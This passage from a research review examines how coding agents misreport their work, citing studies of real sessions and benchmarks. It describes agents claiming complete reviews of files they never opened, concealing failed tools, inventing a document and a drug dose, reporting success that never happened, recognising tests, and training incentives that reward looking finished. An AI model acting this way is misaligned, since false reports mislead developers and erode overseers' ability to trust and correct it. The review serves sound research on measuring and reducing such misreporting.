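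The matching errors matter more for a small difference the researchers found between sessions. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 2.5) when the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written, although the paper's abstract describes omission as unrelated to later correction. In a session of 59 actions, 1.6 points is about one action, so if Haiku was slightly more lenient with one group, that could produce the difference or hide a larger one.

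Even with perfect matching, this comparison would be a poor test of whether omissions cause harm. Developers change code for many reasons, and in the September release they deleted about 30% of the lines that agents wrote. More importantly, developers can correct only the problems they notice. If the invoice report omits the new library, the developer has no reason to change anything until the export breaks on another machine. An omission that hides a fault could make correction less likely, so the weak link between omissions and corrections is not evidence that omissions are harmless.

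### Do reports drift back toward the plan?

Reports resembled the plan more than the log in only 39% of sessions, and the median repair index, which measures this difference, was zero. But the index tended to be higher when the agent's actions diverged more from its plan, with a correlation of 0.55. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when an agent abandons its plan, its report tends to drift back toward that plan.

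This would matter a lot to a reviewer, because the report would be least accurate when the agent had changed course. But part of the pattern follows from the formulas. When divergence is zero, every planned step appears in the log in order, so any series of reported steps found in the plan is also in the log. Repair can therefore be positive only when divergence is above zero.

The log also affects both scores in the same direction. If the software files a test run under the wrong type, the log appears to lack a step that the agent planned, took and reported, which can raise divergence and repair together. The researchers found that 95% of the effect remained after they adjusted for the lengths of the plan, log and report, but that adjustment doesn't remove the overlap. Pairing each report and log with a plan from an unrelated session would help check for it. Any correlation that remained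 would come from the formulas rather than from the way agents write.

The six action types are also broad. In the invoice example, the abandoned repair and the final one both count as writing, so reporting one instead of the other would not change the index. It also isn't always clear which plan to use. In 535 sessions, the agent had both a task list and a prose plan, and the two matched with an F1 of only 0.275. Drift toward the plan is plausible, but this study provides only weak evidence for it.

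### Measuring the omissions that matter

A better measure would start with the actions and facts that could change a reviewer's decision, such as irreversible commands. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 1,148 actions in the corpus, or one in 310, matched patterns for these commands, which include recursive deletions and forced pushes that can overwrite shared history. They did not report how many of these actions the agents mentioned, which would have been more informative for a reviewer than the overall omission score.

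In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) had 14 combinations of model and agent software each complete 18 runs on small coding tasks. Parikh counted the runs in which the agent used a destructive command without mentioning it, said that tests passed without running any, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, did one of these things in five runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the others never did. The count mixes omissions with false claims, and small tasks are easier to report in full, but it gives a very different impression from an omission score of 0.906.

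A list of dangerous commands is not enough, however. It would miss the new library in the invoice example, and it would also miss the fact that the agent never reran the payments tests, which is not an action at all. Suppose these are the two facts that the developer most needs, and compare three versions of the report:

| Version of the report | Actions mentioned | Omission score | Important facts missing |
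|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 of 14 | 0.79 | 2 of 2 |
| Adds the search and the two files opened | 6 of 14 | 0.57 | 2 of 2 |
| Adds the new library and the tests not rerun | 4 of 14 | 0.71 | 0 of 2 |

The third version is clearly the best for the developer, but the omission score prefers the second.

To check a report for omissions, someone has to choose the important facts before looking at it, because missing information leaves no text to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. They built an automatic test of whether a summary depends on a chosen fact in its source, and tried it on 80 pairs of summaries in which one covered the fact and the other omitted it. After they adjusted for harmless changes of wording, the test scored between 0.59 and 0.62 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, so omissions can be hard to detect automatically even when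 the researcher knows which fact to look for.

Medical researchers have done more to determine which omissions matter. *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023) weights each missing fact by how much it would matter to a practitioner. Lin and colleagues trained a model on thousands of old summaries to predict which sentences a clinician would include, then looked for highly ranked sentences that an AI-written summary didn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed ten suspected omissions for each of 25 patients. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten, compared with 3.3 when a general-purpose model chose the candidates. No comparable archive of expert summaries exists for long coding-agent runs. Sun and colleagues instead identified important decisions from users' later complaints, which can't reveal decisions that nobody noticed.

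The measure would also need to check whether the report gives enough detail about each fact. In one software repair studied by Xu and colleagues, the agent discovered that changing a password could cause a server error for users logged in on another device, but its reports didn't make clear when this would happen. Two people examined a sample of the facts that a reader could not recover from reports, and estimated that the reports had mentioned 55% to 59% of them without enough detail. Adding a bare mention of such a fact didn't help the reader, while adding evidence from the log raised accuracy by 19 percentage points. Some of that gain came from evidence that closely repeated the wording of the expected answer.

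Xu and colleagues also provide the best evidence here that reports omit important facts as well as trivial ones. Two models independently labelled which questions would matter to a supervisor. On the 125 questions that both labelled relevant, a reader answered 55% correctly from the reports and 91% from the complete record. It was unclear whether the agents covered relevant facts better than irrelevant ones, because the result depended on which model labelled the questions and how the researchers weighted the sample.

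In a further test, a model acting as the supervisor wrote the agent's next instructions. Adding a fact that the reports had failed to convey changed those instructions 19 percentage points more often than adding a fact already known. There was less evidence that the new instructions used the added fact, and no human supervisors took part. But the test result is much closer to what a reviewer needs to know than the share of actions a report mentions, because it shows whether the missing information would have changed the next instructions.

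## False claims in work reports from real coding sessions

A false claim can do more harm than an omission because it gives the developer a reason to stop checking. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from real sessions with the records of the work and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 reports (37.24%). Some of these claims may be true, as "All tests pass" may be in the invoice example, because they also counted a claim as unfaithful if the records merely failed to support it.

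### Two samples from the same corpus

The researchers wanted to know what kinds of false claims agents make and how often. They drew a separate sample for each question from the SWE-chat corpus, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used.

To study the kinds of false claims, they started from 1,221 episodes that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept an episode if a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. This gave them 395 claims. They could classify 339 of these, but couldn't establish from the surviving records what state the work had been in for the other 56. Two researchers classified the claims independently, with an average kappa of 0.757, which is fairly good agreement.

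These admitted claims can't be used to estimate how common false claims are, because the researchers selected them for being wrong. To measure that, they drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each session that had a suitable one. After they excluded reports that were out of scope or unclear, 435 remained. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the labels. A report could count as unfaithful even if no user had complained about it.

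### How common false claims were

Of the 435 reports, 62 contained one unfaithful claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. The share of claims that were unfaithful is lower than the share of reports that contained at least one. The error rates that Yang and colleagues give for FaithDetector, their automatic checker, imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims in its test were unfaithful. Most of these must come from the 57 reports with three or more, because the other reports can account for at most 148.

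This clustering helps a reviewer who checks only a couple of claims, since the worst reports contain several false ones. But the reports in the test averaged about six claims each, and a reviewer who checks two of six at random will miss a single false claim two-thirds of the time.

The researchers didn't label a claim unfaithful just because the agent hadn't tested it. In one report, the agent claimed that installing some packages had created a file listing their versions. The agent hadn't checked for the file, but the researchers accepted the claim because the installer normally creates one. In another report, the agent described a list as having "infinite scroll" when users had to press a "Load more" button. The developer would notice that button quickly, whereas a false claim that a security fix is live could go unnoticed for months. The 37% figure counts both kinds of error equally,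 so it does not measure how often reports cause harm.

A study by the AI research lab Transluce, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), reached a similar figure with a different method. The study used a model to judge whether the agent's messages would give a reasonable user too favourable a picture of the work when the agent had the information to give an accurate one. The study found this "overselling" in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. It rated 1.8% of sessions as severe, either because the consequences were serious, such as untested code going into production, or because the agent's conduct was flagrant, such as inventing test results.

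The two percentages are not directly comparable. A session can contain many reports, which gives an agent more chances to oversell, but Transluce ignored errors that wouldn't mislead a user about anything important. It ran the same judge on 3,627 of its own sessions and found overselling in only 5.7% of them, so the rate evidently varies a lot with the users, the projects and the models. Nearly four in five of the SWE-chat sessions Transluce judged used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, so another company should not assume that 37% of its own agents' reports contain a false claim.

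Even within SWE-chat, the 37% figure is approximate. With 435 reports, chance alone could move it by four or five percentage points either way. Taking one report per session gives less weight to reports from long conversations, and the sample over-represents sessions with good records. Some claims remained unresolved, and the researchers counted a report as unfaithful only if they identified a specific unfaithful claim. They therefore present the figure as a description of their sample, not as an estimate for the whole corpus.

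### Four kinds of false claim

Yang and colleagues sorted the 339 admitted claims into four categories and eleven subtypes. A few claims belong to more than one category, so the percentages add up to slightly more than 100.

| Category | Claims | Share of the 339 | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | Incomplete work called complete (110), conditions the work doesn't handle (71), an intermediate result treated as proof (56) |
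| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | Wrong check results (21), actions (13) or quantities (11) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | Unsupported causes (25), incorrect rules (17) |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | Wrong object (13), version (12) or source (3) |

One agent misreported what it had observed after running Biome, a program that checks code for errors. The agent had filtered the output down to one line, which showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and it reported "All clean". Biome can print that line alongside a list of errors, so the line only showed that the check had run. A later check found a formatting error.

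An agent was investigating why a tool called Fractor had not printed its usual message on finishing. It told the user that Fractor doesn't print the message in a dry run, which changes no files. The user then supplied output from a dry run that included the message, which showed that the agent was wrong and left the original problem unexplained.

Misattributed evidence can be harder to spot because the evidence is real. In one session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had succeeded, but on the old version, which was still running. The system had not yet begun to build the new one.

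In one case from the largest category, overstated success, an agent had to update an existing pull request. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request had not changed, because the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main project instead of the pull request's branch in the contributor's own copy. The tests could not have caught this because they checked the code, not where the agent pushed it.

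The taxonomy includes only errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted, so it probably overrepresents the kinds that are easy to notice. A developer can discover that a feature doesn't work by trying it, but would have to compare version numbers to discover that a health check was for the wrong release. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of the unfaithful claims that nobody challenges than of those in the taxonomy.

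### How real work can support a false claim

In these cases, the agent had usually done real work but claimed more than that work justified. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it would run in, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The test had missed the problem because it didn't use the real program's services. An accurate report would have said that the plugin started in isolation and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program. That extra sentence would have added almost nothing to the reading time.

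Tests can also miss the case where the code fails. In another session, the agent was asked to give every database table of a certain type the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But if a table already had a particular kind of key, the code stopped before creating the indexes, and the tests didn't cover such tables.

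A diff would not necessarily expose a false claim. One agent had to replace text boxes with drop-down menus on a web page. After it edited a form component and the program built successfully, the agent reported "All changes are in place". But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes. A reviewer reading the diff would have seen a sensible edit to the form, but not the other controls, because the agent had not changed them.

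Links from claims to evidence have a similar weakness. In the pull-request case, a developer who followed a link from "Done" to the test output would have found 225 passing tests. To catch the error, the developer would also have had to ask whether those tests showed that the pull request was up to date, and then look at the pull request. Checking whether evidence is sufficient takes longer than checking that it exists and requires more knowledge of the project, so the cost model's four minutes per check may be too low for such claims.

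### What developers complained about

Tang and colleagues studied false reports as one of several reasons developers object to an agent's work. They combined 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat with 14,789 that developers had exported with another tool, SpecStory, giving 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. They used GPT-5.4 to search the conversations for episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent's actions. A second pass discarded almost half the candidates because the quoted evidence didn't support them, which left 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

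Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes. It was the third most common problem, after breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misunderstanding what the developer wanted (26.95%). An episode could have more than one label. In one example, a developer asked the agent to recheck a task item by item. The agent reported that all 10 items were in place and the feature was complete. The developer tried it and immediately got an error, because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

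The 22.58% is a share of visible complaints, so it can rise even when false reports become rarer. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while the share of episodes that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose. Yang and colleagues cite the rising share as evidence that unfaithful reporting is a "growing concern", but a change in how people use agents could explain much of the rise.

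Some sessions took place in a code editor and others in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 20.36% of episodes in editors and 26.66% in terminals. But episodes of all kinds were less frequent in terminals, at 0.051 per user message compared with 0.132 in editors. Multiplying each share by its rate gives roughly 2.7 complaints about false reports per 100 messages in editors and 1.4 in terminals. Terminal sessions became more common over the period, which would raise the share of episodes involving false reports while lowering the number of complaints per message. When Tang and colleagues analysed each group separately, the share still rose slightly in both, but neither increase was statistically significant.

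The same figures suggest that most false claims never lead to a complaint. Terminal users complained about false reports 1.4 times per 100 messages, while 37% of the sampled reports contained an unfaithful claim. Many messages don't lead to a work report, but even if only one in ten did, 100 messages would produce about 3.7 reports with an unfaithful claim, more than twice the number of complaints. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sessions and definitions. Some users probably noticed an error and ignored it or fixed the code without commenting.

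Baumann and colleagues found that SWE-chat users objected to or corrected the agent's work after roughly 46% of prompts. Their exchanges with the agent were also mostly short, so they had more chances to notice a false claim than a developer who reads one message after a long run.

### What a false claim costs after a challenge

Yang and colleagues traced what happened after a user challenged a false claim in 286 of the admitted cases. Resolving the problem took an average of 4.29 more user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, because a minority of long cases raised the averages. In the longest tenth of cases, the agent spent more than 32 minutes.

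Even a trivial error could take several steps to correct. One agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, but it had added only four, for a total of ten. After the user questioned the number, the agent recounted and corrected a status file, and the correction then went into a pull request. In the case with the 225 passing tests, the agent first pushed to another branch, which made no difference. It eventually found the contributor's copy of the project, pushed the changes there and confirmed that the pull request had been updated.

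The recorded time covers periods when the model was generating text or a tool was running. It leaves out the gaps between the agent's reply and the user's next message, when the user might be reading, testing the program or typing. *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of how coding agents use computing resources, found that these gaps made up 92.3% of total session time, or 64.3% with each gap capped at an hour. At the lower share, 12.71 minutes of agent time would come with about 23 minutes of gaps. That is an upper guess at the user's effort, since some of the time would go to lunch or other work.

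Suppose instead that each turn takes two minutes of the user's attention and that the user waits while the agent works. In the cost model, the log of a typical 60-action session takes 15 minutes to read and a summary takes two, so the summary saves 13 minutes.

| Follow-up after a challenge | Agent time | User turns | User time at two minutes per turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5.6 minutes | 3 | 6 minutes | 11.6 minutes |
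| Mean | 12.7 minutes | 4.3 | 8.6 minutes | 21.3 minutes |
| 90th percentile | 32.3 minutes | 9 | 18 minutes | 50.3 minutes |

With the median figures, the follow-up takes up most of the 13 minutes the summary saved. With the averages, it takes eight minutes more than the summary saved, and a follow-up at the 90th percentile cancels the savings from almost four reports. If users challenged every report that contained an unfaithful claim, follow-up would average 0.3724 × 21.3, or about eight minutes per report, and the summary would save five minutes instead of 13.

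This calculation probably overstates the time lost to the false claim itself, because some of the follow-up was work that the agent still had to do. If the agent had reported that the pull request was not yet up to date, someone would still have had to find the right branch and push the changes. The false claim added the time it took the user to discover the problem and convince the agent of it. Users can also do something else while the agent works, and counting only their own two minutes per turn lowers the average follow-up to about three minutes per report.

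False claims may do harm beyond the time spent on repairs. The researchers labelled 40.28% of user messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. The figure was still 30.71% after they removed the messages in which users first challenged a claim. Some of the difference may come from broken software, which annoys people however the agent describes it. But a developer who has caught one false report may well spend longer checking the next.

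The calculation also assumes that users notice every false claim, and they don't. If they challenged only one in ten of the reports with false claims, the average follow-up would fall from eight minutes per report to less than one, and the summary would appear to save more than 12 of the 13 minutes. The errors in the other nine would remain in the work. A company that measured only the time its developers spend on reviews and repairs would therefore get better figures when they missed more errors.

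## Controlled tests of whether agents report unfinished work

Researchers who study real sessions have to reconstruct what an agent did, and they can easily miss an error that nobody noticed. In a controlled test, they choose the task, plant errors in the material and record everything the agent reads. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) does this with OverclaimBench, five tasks in which an agent reviews a large collection of files. The agent left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

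### Five reviews with planted defects

Each of the five tasks requires a one-page brief. Three concern code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of a company's server configuration (100 files) and a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files). The other two concern text. The agent vets 240 mathematical proofs in one and picks the most urgent work from a software team's backlog of 519 documents in the other. The researchers planted 15 defects across the five collections, including a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off and a nightly backup that had been failing for weeks but reported success.

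Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. The eight commercial models ran in their makers' own coding tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. All the tools worked, and every collection fit in every commercial model's context window. The prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review, so an agent that skipped files could have answered honestly by saying so.

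Ordinary software used the action log to determine which files the agent had touched. A file counted as touched if the agent saw at least one line found only in that file. The agent could see the line by opening the file, by searching it or through a subagent, but seeing only the file's name did not count.

This rule is very lenient. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. In one run that passed, GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs and checking their steps, but it had seen only 57% of the lines. Under a stricter rule, more reviews would have counted as unfinished and more claims as false.

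If a run touched every file, it automatically received the verdict "all files touched". For the other runs, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and chose one of three verdicts. The verdict was "admission" if the report disclosed the gap, "omission" if it neither mentioned the gap nor claimed that the agent had read everything, and "overclaiming" if it reported work as done when the agent's own record showed that it was not.

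| Verdict | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Admission | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Omission | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Overclaiming | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The overclaims varied in size. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the payments service's 221 files and told the user that it had read all 221, "not a sample". It missed a defect in one of the 46 files it had not opened.

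The omissions are harder to judge. In one report on the payments service, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had read from only 136 of them, and many readers would assume it had read them all. In a security audit, the same model listed the areas it had covered without mentioning 25 unopened files. It had read all four files that contained defects, so a reviewer might reasonably not care about the omission. The share of incomplete runs with an explicit false claim, 52.8%, is therefore firmer evidence of misreporting than the 80.4% that includes omissions.

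The model that assigned the verdicts was at least consistent. When the researchers had it judge each incomplete run eight times, all eight verdicts matched in 91.1% of cases, and most disagreements were between omission and overclaiming. Its task was also fairly easy, because it was given the list of untouched files instead of having to work out from the log what the agent had read.

### What a claim of full coverage was worth

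Even if all 366 runs that touched every file also claimed a complete review, 409 of the resulting 775 claims would be false. On these tasks, a reader would have been right slightly more often by disbelieving such claims than by believing them.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so the claim gave little indication of how much an agent had read. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more likely to report that a review was incomplete.

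The models misled readers in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 left a review incomplete, it made a false claim 59% of the time and disclosed the gap the rest of the time. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but didn't mention the gap in another 66%. A company that counted only false claims would strongly prefer Grok, even though Grok disclosed the gap less often.

Skipping files mattered because agents rarely found defects in lines they had not read. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not. On average, a report that falsely claimed full coverage missed 1.8 of about three planted defects, and it took no longer to read than an honest one.

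Agents missed 1,702 defects, counting each defect once for every run that missed it. Of these, only 22% were in runs whose reports disclosed that the review was partial, 58% were in runs with an omission or a false claim, and 20% were in runs that touched every file. A reviewer who distrusted only the false claims would still miss the defects in the last group.

Admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were generally harder to spot, so the 76.8% miss rate for candid agents in the table does not necessarily mean that they did the worst work. The mix of tasks also affects the comparison between 58.2% and 32.4%, so the difference is not an exact measure of the harm caused by skipping files.

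In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 found two of the three defects. It reported in two sentences that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and that the main gap was the 113 proofs it had not read. A reviewer who read those sentences would know to have someone check the unread proofs next.

### Giving the reading to subagents

If agents skip files because there are too many, sharing the work among subagents should help. In a second experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use subagents in half the runs and forbade subagents in the other half.

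| Result | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete runs that hid the gap or overclaimed | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Incomplete runs that disclosed the gap | 66 | 12 |

Subagents improved the reviews but did not make agents more candid about incomplete ones. In the Claude family, incomplete runs became significantly more likely to mislead the reader. But fewer runs were incomplete, so the share of all runs that misled the reader fell from 46% to about 31%. A reviewer would probably still prefer the subagents, but should be even less reassured by a report that mentions no gaps.

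One possible reason is that the main agent knows only what its subagents tell it. Its report summarizes their summaries, so it may not mention a file that a subagent skipped. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

### Tests that block the task or check the result

OverclaimBench tasks are long but possible. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that they had made impossible, for example by breaking the tool that reads files or asking for a document that didn't exist. Depending on the type of obstacle, the models concealed the problem in 54% to 76% of runs on average. One agent found no dose for a blood-thinning drug, according to its log, but gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation in its answer. When the requested document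 did not exist, the agents wrote a fake one and passed it off as real in 45% of runs.

Some of the concealment came from the answer format. Many tasks required a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to report a failure. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the rate of concealment fell by between 23 and 40 percentage points. A company that gives its agents a template for work reports should therefore probably include a space for unfinished work.

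Telling the same three models not to guess and to report any problems also helped, but they still concealed the problem in 25% to 50% of runs. *DecepEval* (2026) instead pressured agents to report success, in one case by warning that an honest report would bring an immediate penalty. The agents deceived more often under pressure in all three kinds of task.

A third method compares the agent's closing claim with the final state of the system, regardless of what the agent read. For instance, an agent might tell a customer that it had processed a refund when the database contained no refund. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations and wrongly reported success in 616 (36%) of them.

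That is only 6% of all the conversations, because the agents usually succeeded. If every successful agent also reported success, about 7% of the success reports were false, compared with more than half of the claims of full coverage in OverclaimBench. The reliability of a success report depends on both how often the agent fails and how honestly it reports failure. A company could therefore get more reliable success reports by giving its agents easier tasks, even if the agents were no more honest.

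False success made up almost half of the failures in the airline and retail conversations, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check whether the repair had worked. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can see the result, but Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because telecom was the only setting of this kind and differed from the others in other ways.

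### Whether newer models do better

The OverclaimBench percentages do not estimate rates for ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues used large collections and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Results also varied a lot between the five tasks, so even 1,140 runs do not show how agents would behave on a different task. The researchers share the files only with people they approve, to keep the defects out of future training data, and this makes the results harder to reproduce.

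The models tested are no longer the latest, either. They included Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and, in November, Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Developers now measure false reports themselves and publish some results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

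Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes a score for falsely claiming to have finished work. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, one model tried to provoke bad behaviour and another scored the result. The new model made false completion claims less often than earlier ones, but its scores for leaving out important facts and failing to disclose its own poor work were broadly similar to those of other recent models. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, since they depend on Anthropic's choice of scenarios, which include relatively few very long runs.

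Anthropic also searched its models' training runs for final reports that clearly contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of tasks, the rate fell from 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Fable 5's rate across all its training tasks was 0.20%, but it overclaimed in 39% of OverclaimBench runs. Anthropic's classifier flagged only clear-cut cases and covered a much wider range of tasks, while OverclaimBench focuses on a situation where agents often fall short. The rate in a company's own work could be far from both figures.

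Another of Anthropic's tests suggests a possible reason for the gap. A model had to summarise a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. According to Digital Applied (2026), a technology company's blog, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time and Fable 5 only 4.6%. A failed test leaves an error message in the record, while an unopened file leaves no trace, so newer models may have become much better at reporting failures they can see without becoming equally good at noticing what they haven't done. The two tests differ in too many ways to establish this.

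Low scores are also less reassuring if the model behaves well because it recognises a test. The blogger cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its simulated sessions. In 43% of them, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. Anthropic said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

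### Training that rewards looking finished

The leading explanation is that training teaches models to make their work look finished. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by having it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that a grader, which may be a person, a model or a program, scores highly. If the grader can't tell a complete review from a false report of one, both earn the same reward, and the false report takes much less work.

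A simple calculation shows when lying would pay. Suppose that a claim of complete work earns 1 point if the grader believes it and nothing if the grader catches a gap, which happens with probability *p*. An honest report of partial work earns *h* points. The false claim earns more on average when

1 − *p* > *h*

If honest partial work earns 0.6 points, the grader has to catch more than 40% of false claims for honest reports to score higher on average than false ones. Raising the reward for honest partial work to 0.9 lowers that threshold to 10%, but then the agent gains little by finishing the job. The incentive is therefore hard to fix without a grader that can check the work.

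Some evidence suggests that confident reports mislead graders. Advani asked five models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. The best model ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The three judges examined most closely gave higher completion scores to conversations that ended in confident language, whatever the outcome. Smyth and colleagues also cite research in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without a corresponding gain in accuracy.

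The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI. Smyth and colleagues recount that the company attributed its o3 model's false claims about its actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. This seems to have worked in similar situations. GPT-5 was the only model tested by Guo and colleagues that never concealed that a requested document did not exist. But it concealed 62.5% of failures when the file-reading tool was broken. The later GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Either the effect of training on impossible tasks did not carry over to tedious ones, or other parts of the training outweighed it.

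When Anthropic monitored a training phase of Mythos 5.1, it found that most long coding attempts at the start of the phase included reasoning about how the work would be graded, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned a grader. The rate stayed fairly constant as training went on, so this phase does not seem to have created the habit. Anthropic believes that most of these attempts did not involve exploiting the grader.

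Smyth and colleagues suggest a second possibility, in which the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks are easy enough that the model always finishes them, "do the work" and "report that the work is done" earn the same reward. The model could learn the second goal, and nobody would notice until it was given a task long enough that it skipped parts. In that case, a better grader would not help unless the training also included tasks that the model sometimes leaves unfinished.

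Other explanations don't depend much on rewards for false claims. Guo and colleagues point out that a tool failure often appears as a brief line of text, which the model may treat as a minor glitch. This can't explain the OverclaimBench results, because the tools worked there. A model may also write the report that normally follows a finished review without checking it against what happened. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, in some of its reports it restated the faulty step in its correct form and certified that it had checked every line. The model had been given the whole file and had nothing to gain from skipping part of it.

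Ignorance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because concealment fell by 33 to 48 percentage points when Guo and colleagues explicitly asked for honesty. The models could evidently recognise many of the failures they would otherwise have hidden. But this doesn't show that training rewards caused them to hide the failures, and Smyth and colleagues did not test that. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same long tasks, grading the first on its final report alone and the second on its report checked against the action log. If the first copy overclaimed more often on new tasks, that would be strong evidence that the reward was responsible.

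## Experiments in which people check agent runs through summaries

A misleading report does harm only if its reader accepts it. In several small experiments, researchers gave people an agent's work with a summary or a reorganised record of the run, and watched how they checked it. Better presentation generally saved time and left people more confident, but the experiments that counted missed errors found little or no clear reduction in them.

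Most of these experiments used agents that browse the web to answer questions, so the reviewers had no diff or test results to check. The most detailed evidence comes from three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

### The price of aquarium tickets

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI, the interface from the pizza example, to run three tasks at once. The interface showed every action, a short summary of each group of actions, screenshots and a final answer. Participants could also edit the agent's plan or take over the browser. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result.

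One task was to work out how much a family with two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits in a year. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer.

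The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents can claim a different price. Two participants noticed the assumption, one because Magentic-UI raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

Some invented prices show how much these assumptions can matter. Suppose the agent reports that an adult ticket costs $40, a child's ticket $30 and a year of passes for the family $300, and that the two-year-old gets in free.

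| What is true of the prices and the family | Tickets for four visits | Saving from the passes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent assumed | $440 | $140 |
| The child's ticket really costs $25 | $420 | $120 |
| The family also gets $5 off each ticket as residents | $360 | $60 |
| The family also visits on days when each ticket costs $5 less | $300 | nothing |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but a summary that reads "Annual passes would save you $140" leaves out the assumptions behind it. One more sentence could state them: "This assumes that you live outside Washington, that you visit on full-price days and that a child's ticket costs $30, which I couldn't confirm." The family knows where it lives and when it is likely to visit, so it could correct the first two assumptions in seconds and would need to check the website only for the ticket price.

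Reviewers can't easily guess which assumptions an agent has made, even after seeing what it assumed in a similar run. Magentic-UI consistently treated the family as non-residents at the aquarium, where visitors have to tick a box to claim residency. But it consistently treated them as residents when asked a similar question about the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page.

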